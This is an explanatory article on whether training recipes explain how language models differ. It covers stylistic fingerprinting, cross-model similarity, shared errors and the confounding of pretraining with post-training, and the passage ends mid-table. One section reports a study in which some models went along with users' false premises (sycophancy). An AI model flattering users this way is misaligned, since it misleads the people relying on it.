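# Whether training recipes explain differences in how language models behave

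## What a training recipe and a behavioural profile are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on such models, and people who use several of them soon notice differences. The assistants differ in how often they qualify their claims, which words they favour, which way they lean on contested questions and where they make mistakes, though in other respects they are surprisingly alike.

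People often explain both the differences and the similarities in models' behaviour by how developers built them. For example, they may attribute one model's differences to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without labelled data, and another's to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may also say that two models behave similarly because both use grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by letting parts of the network share stored values.

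Published research includes explanations of this kind. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* links the two assistants' strengths and limitations to their training, and contrasts DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which relies on labelled data. *Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management* finds that DeepSeek-R1 did better than ChatGPT-4o on questions about urticaria (hives), and offers DeepSeek's large-scale reinforcement learning, reward modelling and distillation as a possible reason. *Chain-of-Interaction* (2024), which applies language models to psychiatric conversations, introduces Llama 2 and Mistral by their grouped-query attention and RLHF, and credits RLHF with making Mistral's replies more human-like. All three works study finished products and infer the link from training to behaviour from what developers have published. None of them tests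 whether the behaviour disappears when a model is trained without the step in question.

### Behavioural profiles

A behavioural profile is a model's measured tendencies across many prompts. A single strange answer is weak evidence of a tendency, since assistants usually pick their words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. Researchers therefore measure rates over many answers, such as how often a model hedges with a phrase like "it depends". They ask about immigration policy in several wordings to see whether the answers lean to one side. To test for a framing effect, they describe the same choice once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of lives lost, and record how often the model's pick changes. The profile also includes the model's typical errors and its favourite words, which are those that occur far more often in its output than in other models' output or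 in human writing.

A model's capability, meaning how often it succeeds at a task, is separate from its behavioural profile. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (2025) measured both accuracy and output similarity on text-classification tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than Claude and, in most cases, more accurate than Gemini, GPT and Llama. Yet its outputs were most similar to those of Claude and Gemini, even though Claude was more accurate and Gemini usually less.

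DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models started from the same base and went through different later training. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* tested both on questions from nineteen years of the exam. Their average scores were almost the same, although R1 is well ahead of V3 on a mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models also got many of the same questions wrong. These shared mistakes are part of their behavioural profiles, and a comparison of average scores, which measure capability, would have missed them.

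### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, lists 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush and then, where an assistant would stop, continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a deadline in an internet gambling law.

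Many developers add midtraining, a late and smaller stage of pretraining on selected data. Xiaomi's ran from the 22nd to the 26th trillion tokens, with extra code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it added to pretraining the kind of question-and-answer examples used in later training. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, part of a course on post-training, says midtraining and the first stage of post-training are now "almost indistinguishable in some ways", since both seed the model's reasoning behaviour. A recent base model may therefore have already seen many assistant-style answers, which matters to anyone who wants to treat it as a clean starting point.

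Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. When the demonstrations answer instructions, people often call this instruction tuning. In the early recipes, people wrote the demonstrations. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took chat responses from GLM-5, competitive-programming solutions from GPT-OSS-120B and mathematics from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, all made by other companies.

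Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In RLHF, people make these judgements, and the developer first trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The main model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

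Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with test cases. The model attempts each problem several times. Under GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek uses, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Lambert sees making worse attempts less likely as the big difference from SFT, which can only move a model towards the examples it receives.

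Each of these algorithms, taken alone, is a training method. A training recipe is the whole post-training procedure: the algorithms, the data the developer ran them on, the order of the stages and the output format, which is easy to overlook. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a model to work in three reasoning modes, each with a different length penalty. For the most thorough mode, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to the prompt to record every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. A researcher who measured verbosity or hedging in one mode would probably get a different profile in another, even though the model and recipe are the same.

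### What "RL without labelled data" can mean

The phrase covers at least three procedures, and they withhold different things from the model.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, so the model was not trained on worked solutions written by people. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known correct one or the code passed its tests, with an additional reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. It would be accurate to describe this as training without demonstrations, but not as training without labels, because a correct answer attached to a question is a label.

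R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with more training stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next, it had the model generate candidate answers, kept the best, and ran SFT again on these together with non-reasoning data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, puts this second SFT set at about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning followed. Writers often confuse the two models. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025), for instance, attributes part of R1's low training cost to the elimination of SFT, but only R1-Zero was trained without SFT.

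Other researchers do remove the answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this unsupervised RLVR and sort its methods by where the reward comes from. One family uses agreement. *TTRL* (2025) has the model answer an unlabelled question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that matches it. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) discusses this alongside Intuitor, a confidence-based method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Intuitor's reward is high when the model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next tokens and low when it spreads them evenly. Both methods train only on questions. The reward, as *TTRL* and *SpeCal* (2026) both set it up, comes from the model's own attempts, so a popular wrong answer earns the same reward as a popular right one.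 He, Zuo and colleagues also describe rewards that come from outside the model but need no human labels, such as one for correctly predicting the next stretch of ordinary text, where the text itself serves as the key.

"AI feedback" can also mean that no human supplied the preference judgements, as with R1's reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek generated pairs of responses and asked its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. It averaged the verdicts and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For DeepSeek-V4, the company dropped the separate reward model for tasks that a program cannot check. Instead, the model in training grades responses itself against written rubrics, and DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

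R1's training used demonstrations, an answer key, machine-generated helpfulness preferences and labelled safety data (106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe). Anyone who attributes R1's manner to "reinforcement learning without labelled data" therefore needs to specify which labels were missing. Most of the possible answers can be ruled out without an experiment, because R1 was trained with those labels.

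### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Timbers (2026) judge in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. The table lists, in order, the post-training stages of eight models.

| Model | Date | Post-training stages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | March 2022 | SFT on human demonstrations → reward model from human comparisons → reinforcement learning | Lambert and Timbers |
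| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds of: reward model selects among sampled responses → SFT → DPO | Lambert and Timbers |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2024 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Lambert and Timbers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Small SFT → RLVR → SFT on selected outputs → reinforcement learning with answer checks and reward models | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | December 2025 | Separate "Think" and "Instruct" branches, each SFT → DPO → RLVR | Lambert and Timbers |
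| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT → specialist teachers → distillation into one student | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, each SFT → reinforcement learning; then distillation into one student | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | SFT → RLVR → two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

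Even the early rows do not fit a single label. Meta trained a reward model for Llama 3 but used it only to filter responses, not for reinforcement learning. Saying that InstructGPT and Llama 3 "both had RLHF" therefore obscures a difference in method.

When developers mixed mathematics, coding and tool use in one reinforcement-learning run, improving one skill tended to worsen another, which Xiaomi's report calls the see-saw effect. The 2026 recipes in the table address this by training a separate specialist for each domain, then merging the specialists into one student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes its own response to a prompt. The specialist for that domain, acting as the teacher, then calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets a signal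 at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole response.

The teachers can be trained by different methods. In Xiaomi's tests, the best teacher for competition mathematics was trained with reinforcement learning and the best for web browsing with SFT, while no specialist beat the student on a test of general knowledge. NVIDIA trained its chat teacher through several rounds of RLHF. For its factuality teacher, it combined checkable tasks, RLHF data and a reward for declining to answer when unsure. That reward is directly relevant to hedging, but it reached the final model indirectly, through one of more than ten teachers.

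Merging itself can change a model's performance. Xiaomi's student dropped from 90.1 to 86.2 on a creative-writing benchmark during merging, while its mathematics improved. NVIDIA found that teachers from very different training pipelines did not merge well with the student. Its researchers suspected that different SFT data had given teacher and student different reasoning patterns, so they added a short round of SFT on the teachers' data before the merge. They did not isolate the cause.

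The pattern has since spread, but it is not universal. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one student. Lambert and Timbers place Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 closer to R1, because Microsoft combined its specialists through SFT on their written reasoning and then ran more reinforcement learning. They also found no mention of multi-teacher distillation in the Kimi K2.5 report.

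Few current models are purely "an SFT model" or "an RL model". Nemotron 3 Ultra learned first from demonstrations written by DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, GLM and MiniMax models, then from checkable problems, then from teacher models whose own training included RLHF. If it hedges more than a rival, any of these stages could be responsible, as could its pretraining data. Models in the same family can also have different recipes. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used multi-teacher distillation for Super but not for Lightning, which was part of the same release.

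## How distinct and how similar the outputs of language models are

Training recipes can explain differences in behavior only if models behave differently, and researchers who have measured how much models differ seem to have reached opposite conclusions. A classifier can usually identify which assistant wrote an unsigned reply. Yet when a few dozen models each write a metaphor about time, most of the answers compare it to a river.

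### Telling models apart by their text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 texts from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts per model and tested whether it could identify which model wrote each of the remaining texts. If all the models wrote alike, the classifier could do no better than chance. The classifier was a language model adapted to turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing the text.

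A classifier identified which of five chat assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a reply with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. For four smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, where guessing would give 25%, accuracy was 96.3% for the instruction-tuned versions and 87.3% for the base versions. Classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were at least 88% accurate on others. The classifier could barely tell apart replies that one model produced under different sampling methods, so sampling settings explain little of the difference between models.

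The two tests differ too much to attribute the nine-point gap between the instruction-tuned models (96.3%) and the base models (87.3%) to post-training. The instruction-tuned models answered prompts from a dialogue dataset and always chose the most probable next token. The base models continued passages of web text, with some randomness and a penalty on repetition. The base models were also quite distinct before any post-training. The classifier separated five of the six pairs with more than 95% accuracy, and only Llama and Qwen were harder to tell apart, at 81.7%.

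Sun and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a matched pair (two checkpoints that differ in a known training step). The classifier told their outputs apart with 96.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Sun and colleagues do not say which prompts the two versions answered. If each version kept the prompts from its own group, the classifier may partly have learned to tell web text from dialogue.

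Models in the same family were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Random guessing would give 25%.

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and retrained the classifier to find out what it had relied on. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat assistants | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
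|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

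Word choice alone is often enough to identify which assistant wrote a reply. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the words were shuffled, which destroys grammar and argument. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Using only the first token of a reply gave about 50% accuracy.

Accuracy stayed above 91% when another model had paraphrased the assistants' replies, so favourite words cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the difference probably lies in which points a model makes and how much detail it gives. Paraphrasing may also preserve much of a reply's length and layout, so this test does not isolate meaning. Length is not the main clue, though, because accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the instruction-tuned models were prompted to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words. With a request for plain text, it was 91.4%.

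Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's. The classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The copies shared a base model, a training method and a set of prompts, so the difference must have come from the replies they learned to imitate.

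The evidence that finished products learned from other models' outputs is weaker. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a reply, without any examples from Grok. When they tested it on Grok's replies, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from text that ChatGPT wrote. But the classifier had to choose one of the models in its training data, so it may have chosen ChatGPT because ChatGPT's style is the closest to average.

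### Related, distilled and lightly adapted models

In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) identified models without a neural network, using counts of short word sequences, character sequences and parts of speech. They found that LLaMA models of different sizes used nouns, verbs and other word classes in similar proportions, but that models from BigScience, an open research project, differed markedly from one another, so models in the same family do not always share a style.

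Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how closely related two models can be before a classifier fails to separate them. They collected replies to 799 mostly open-ended prompts and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on features ranging from punctuation to embeddings. With one model from each of eight families, its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy was still 55.9% after another model rewrote every reply and the researchers removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, and the opening and closing words. These figures are lower than those of Sun and colleagues, who had far more text per model and a stronger classifier.

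Comparisons between two models, where chance is 50%, gave a wide range of results:

| Pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 |
| Two releases of DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled student, Minitron 4B | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B and its distilled student, Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its distilled student, Minitron 8B | 99.6 |

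The results for distilled students are compatible with the finding that Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after learning from ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues compared two students of the same source, whereas Modarres and colleagues compared each student with its teacher. Two students can resemble each other while both differ from their teacher. Every student in the table is also smaller than its teacher, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

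Modarres and colleagues controlled their last test more tightly. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trained update. They trained updates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, then applied each one at strengths from 5% to 100%. The stronger the update, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original. Neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the accuracy was mostly close to chance. Only the strength of the update varied, so the differences in the text must come from the weights. Modarres and colleagues point out that when a model is reached through a commercial service, the provider's surrounding software may also leave traces in the text.

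Modarres and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished models differing only in small details, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data. High classification accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause, including a difference in recipe.

Models are easiest to recognise when the prompt leaves them free to choose what to write. On 200 prompts covering five kinds of task, the eight-family classifier was right 95.3% of the time on arguments and advice and 87.8% on creative writing, but only 39.4% on combining supplied notes and 35.9% on rewriting a supplied passage.

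### How alike the answers are

Open-ended prompts have also produced the most striking similarity that researchers have reported. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 questions with no single right answer that people had asked a chatbot. They sampled 50 replies per question from each of more than 70 models. They compared the embeddings of the replies using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

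A single model's replies to the same question were repetitive. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among its 50 replies was above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with AI-written text as possible reasons, but they did not test for causes.

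Jiang and colleagues compared a similarity score of 0.8 with the scores for replies to unrelated questions, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the same data, using pairs of replies that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and at about the same length. Some homogeneity remains, because same-question pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

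The metaphors about time show the same mixture. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each reply instead of using embeddings. The river appeared in 80.5% of replies from fifteen newer models and 90.2% of replies from the 43 models in the original study. The weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3% respectively, and there were many other uncommon images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the results for time overstate how repetitive models are in general.

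Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. People might well choose the river often too, since it is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Models can also make similar mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families on judging whether claims were true. It compared families using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. The correlation between the probes' errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are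 identical. A second type of probe gave 0.42 and 0.35. Among pairs of models of similar size, the difference between same-family and different-family pairs was not statistically significant with either probe.

The drop has little effect on how often both models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens at a rate of

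p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 would raise this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 would raise it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a smaller difference, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with the second type of probe the rate was slightly higher across families. Changing developer therefore did little to avoid shared mistakes, at least as measured by these probes of the models' internals. For written answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found more agreement in errors within families than across them.

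### Why models can be both recognisable and alike

A classifier uses only the features that differ consistently between models, however minor, while a similarity score compares whole replies and so mostly reflects the content they share.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Two models each write a 400-word reply to the same question. The replies have identical words in 300 places, and in each of the other 100 the models choose between two synonyms, such as "but" and "however". Model A picks the first synonym 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time, with every choice independent of the others.

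Two replies from model A match in about 52 of the 100 free places, because both pick the first synonym with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both pick the second with probability 0.4 × 0.4. A reply from A and a reply from B match in about 48. When the 300 fixed words are included, two replies from the same model share 88% of their words and replies from different models share 87%, so by this measure the models are almost the same.

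A classifier can nevertheless count how often a reply uses the first synonym and guess model A if it appears in more than half of the free places. The guess would be right 60% of the time with one free place, about 73% with ten and about 98% with all 100, because the evidence from each slight preference adds up over a long reply.

Sun and colleagues found that replies to the same prompt had a word overlap score of 0.66 when they came from the same assistant and 0.50 when they came from different ones. Embeddings can show less of the difference between models, because the content that models share obscures it. Jiang, Schaeffer and Modarres and their colleagues all used the same OpenAI embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to different questions had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different ones, so the score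 barely depended on which model wrote them. Modarres and colleagues, working with other models, identified the source with 66.0% accuracy from embeddings alone. Accuracy rose to 83.8% after they removed the shared content by subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' replies to each prompt.

A model can be closer to human writing on one measure and still be easier to distinguish from it. McGovern and colleagues found that chat models used parts of speech in proportions slightly closer to those of human writers than base models did, but were easier to tell from human writers.

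Even in the data behind *Artificial Hivemind*, replies cluster by model, though they also overlap across models. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to a question came from an average of about eight of the 25 models. If every model kept entirely to its own style, they would all come from one model, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 replies drawn at random would come from about 22.

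Anyone proposing a training recipe as the cause therefore needs to say which difference or similarity it is meant to explain. A step that changes a few opening phrases could make a model easy to identify without changing its opinions, its choice of ideas or its mistakes. Shared pretraining text might give two models the same ideas and misconceptions even if post-training gave them different writing styles. Neither 97.1% accuracy nor a similarity of 0.8 shows how large a difference a reader would notice, or whether it matters.

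### How reliable the measurements are

To study a specific trait, such as hedging or political leaning, researchers must measure it, and each of the usual methods has its own errors.

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words and phrases from a list, such as "may", "perhaps" and "it depends". This count would include "you may park here", which grants permission, and miss "the evidence is thin", which expresses doubt. It would also rise with the length of the reply unless the researcher divided it by the number of words. Word lists give the same result every time and are easy to check, but they measure only wording. If preference training made a model say "perhaps" less often, the lower count would not prove that the model had become more confident.

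Researchers can instead ask a language model to judge the text. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that such judges prefer text resembling their own output, and that the judges' ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of model. Jiang and colleagues compared model ratings with those of 25 people per reply. The two agreed less well when people disagreed with one another and when replies were of similar quality, both of which are common when the question is about tone or style.

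Judges seem more dependable for obvious traits than for subtle ones. Sun and colleagues asked four different models to describe how ChatGPT's replies differed from Claude's, without naming either. All four reported that ChatGPT gave more detail and used more formatting, but they agreed less about tone. Claude called ChatGPT "authoritative and formal", while Grok called it "warm and informative". Claude was the only judge to describe Claude's replies as cautious. The instructions also required five differences for each pair, so a judge would have had to list five even for two very similar models.

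Questionnaires avoid the need to interpret free text because the model picks from fixed answers, but they introduce response bias. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models both answered "yes" to 30.2% of false claims. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model said "yes" only as often as its probe did, the figure fell to 13.3%. Some models would agree both that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If every statement in a questionnaire on immigration leaned the same way, this tendency to agree could look like a political opinion. Including each statement's opposite would expose the problem.

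The prompt can change any of these results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics, then asked the same models again with an added line that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety, based on how many directions the embeddings spread in, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Developers can add similar instructions to their assistants without users seeing them, so two assistants may behave differently because of their hidden prompts even if their training had the same effect.

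## Why comparing released models cannot identify the cause

Even a perfect measurement of hedging would show only that two models differ, not why. Models from two companies usually differ in their pretraining data, tokenizer (the rules for cutting text into tokens), architecture, size, training recipe, the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Each of these is a confound for the others, a factor that varies together with the supposed cause and could produce the same difference.

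Researchers who use a model through its programming interface can usually set the instructions and the randomness, but they cannot change how the company trained it, and often they cannot find out how it was trained. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the pretraining data of most recent models is not public. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found no public figures for most models even on how much of a test was in the training data, and outsiders cannot measure this overlap without the data.

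### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, model A combines pretraining 1 with recipe 1 and hedges in 40% of its replies, while model B combines pretraining 2 with recipe 2 and hedges in 20%. The difference in recipes could explain the whole gap, or the difference in pretraining could, and both explanations fit the measurements. Recipe 1 could even produce less hedging than recipe 2. If pretraining 1 adds 30 percentage points compared with pretraining 2, and recipe 1 removes 10 compared with recipe 2, the gap is still 20.

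To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to build the two combinations that nobody has released. Suppose they turn out like this:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining 1 | 40% (model A) | 25% |
| Pretraining 2 | 35% | 20% (model B) |

Switching from recipe 2 to recipe 1 adds 15 points with either pretraining (40 − 25 and 35 − 20). Switching from pretraining 2 to pretraining 1 adds 5 points with either recipe (40 − 35 and 25 − 20). The recipe therefore accounts for 15 points of the 20-point difference between A and B, and pretraining accounts for the other 5.

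The sum works out because the recipe has the same effect on both base models, meaning there is no interaction between recipe and base. If pretraining 2 with recipe 1 had given 20% instead of 35%, changing the recipe would shift the result by 15 points on one base and not at all on the other, so "the effect of the recipe" would have no single value. Interactions can occur in practice. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applied the same post-training data to versions of a small model, OLMo-1B, saved at different points in pretraining, and concluded that a very long pretraining run can leave a model less responsive to later training.

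Comparing models from more companies does not help if each model has its own pretraining and its own recipe. Assuming pretraining and recipe do not interact, n such models give n measurements but 2n − 1 unknowns (a baseline, n − 1 differences due to pretraining and n − 1 due to recipes). Two models give two measurements and three unknowns, and eighteen give 18 and 35.

Similarities are no easier to explain. If models A and B both hedged in 30% of replies, the difference in their recipes might have no effect on hedging, or it might have a large effect that the difference in pretraining happened to cancel.

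### Explanations drawn from finished products

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 prompts to eighteen models and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the replies. The larger models did about equally well on abstract reasoning but differed widely in sycophancy, which here means going along with a user's false premise. On a scale where 1 means complete resistance, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored 1.00 and Grok-4 scored 0.25. Pei and colleagues conclude that a model's interactive style is a "direct consequence" of its developer's alignment strategy, or how the developer trained it to behave.

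Pei and colleagues argue that reasoning ability cannot explain the difference, because models with nearly the same reasoning scores reacted in opposite ways. They may well be right, but this rules out only one possible cause. The models also differed in pretraining data, in any training on other models' outputs, and possibly in hidden instructions. Pei and colleagues did not vary any model's alignment training to see what changed.

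The sycophancy scores also rest on only two prompts, one with the premise that the Earth is flat and the other with the premise that the Eiffel Tower was built as a military watchtower. Each is worth up to two points, so Grok-4's 0.25 amounts to one point out of four. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was one of the models being scored and gave itself full marks.

Pei and colleagues make one better comparison, between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version, which they call a control case, could not follow the prompts at all, so the comparison shows that post-training made the model able to take part. But the base version therefore has no sycophancy score to subtract from the Instruct version's 1.00. Comparing two versions of Llama also cannot explain why Grok differs from Claude.

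Pei and colleagues also use training to explain a similarity between models. Sixteen of the eighteen models came out as ISTJ or ESTJ, two Myers-Briggs personality types that stand for a factual, logical and structured manner, and they suggest that RLHF rewards this manner. The prompts are a simpler explanation. Pei and colleagues tested whether a model prefers facts to broader meaning by asking it to summarise the key events of the Apollo 11 mission, and whether it prefers structure by asking it for a three-day travel plan. A model that simply followed these instructions would score as factual and structured.

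In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. He calculated the error on each question as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers had probably leaked into training. Spiro offers three possible reasons: overlapping training data, RLHF that pushes models towards similar habits, and similar architectures. He doesn't test them, and could hardly have done so with these models, because they have all three features in common.

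Training may not be needed to explain some of that correlation. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 because they would be identical each time. Any two forecasters who are often surprised by the same events will have correlated errors on this measure, even if they have nothing else in common.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used questions from psychology experiments on human biases to compare models of different ages and sizes within each of four families, which at least holds the developer constant. On questions about preferences, such as whether to gamble or take a sure amount, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions and Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, more advanced models were more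 rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that heavier use of RLHF explains the human-like preferences, and that more data and computing power explain the rational beliefs, but they did not analyse the mechanisms. Comparing models from the same family does not separate these two explanations, because developers usually change the data, the size and the recipe together when they release a new version.

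### What a shared company or architecture predicts

If models vary in enough ways, statistics can separate some of the causes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt at this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each of the 60,726 pairs of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42.3%, compared with the 12.7% expected if models picked wrong answers at random.

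They then used a regression to estimate how the agreement rate changes with each feature of a pair when the other listed features stay the same. Numerical features such as accuracy are given as the number of standard deviations a model is from the average.

| Feature of the pair | Change in agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Starting value: different companies and architectures, average otherwise | 0.398 |
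| Same company | +0.066 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 |
| One model more accurate, per standard deviation | +0.013 to +0.014 |
| Both more accurate: product of the two accuracies | +0.023 |
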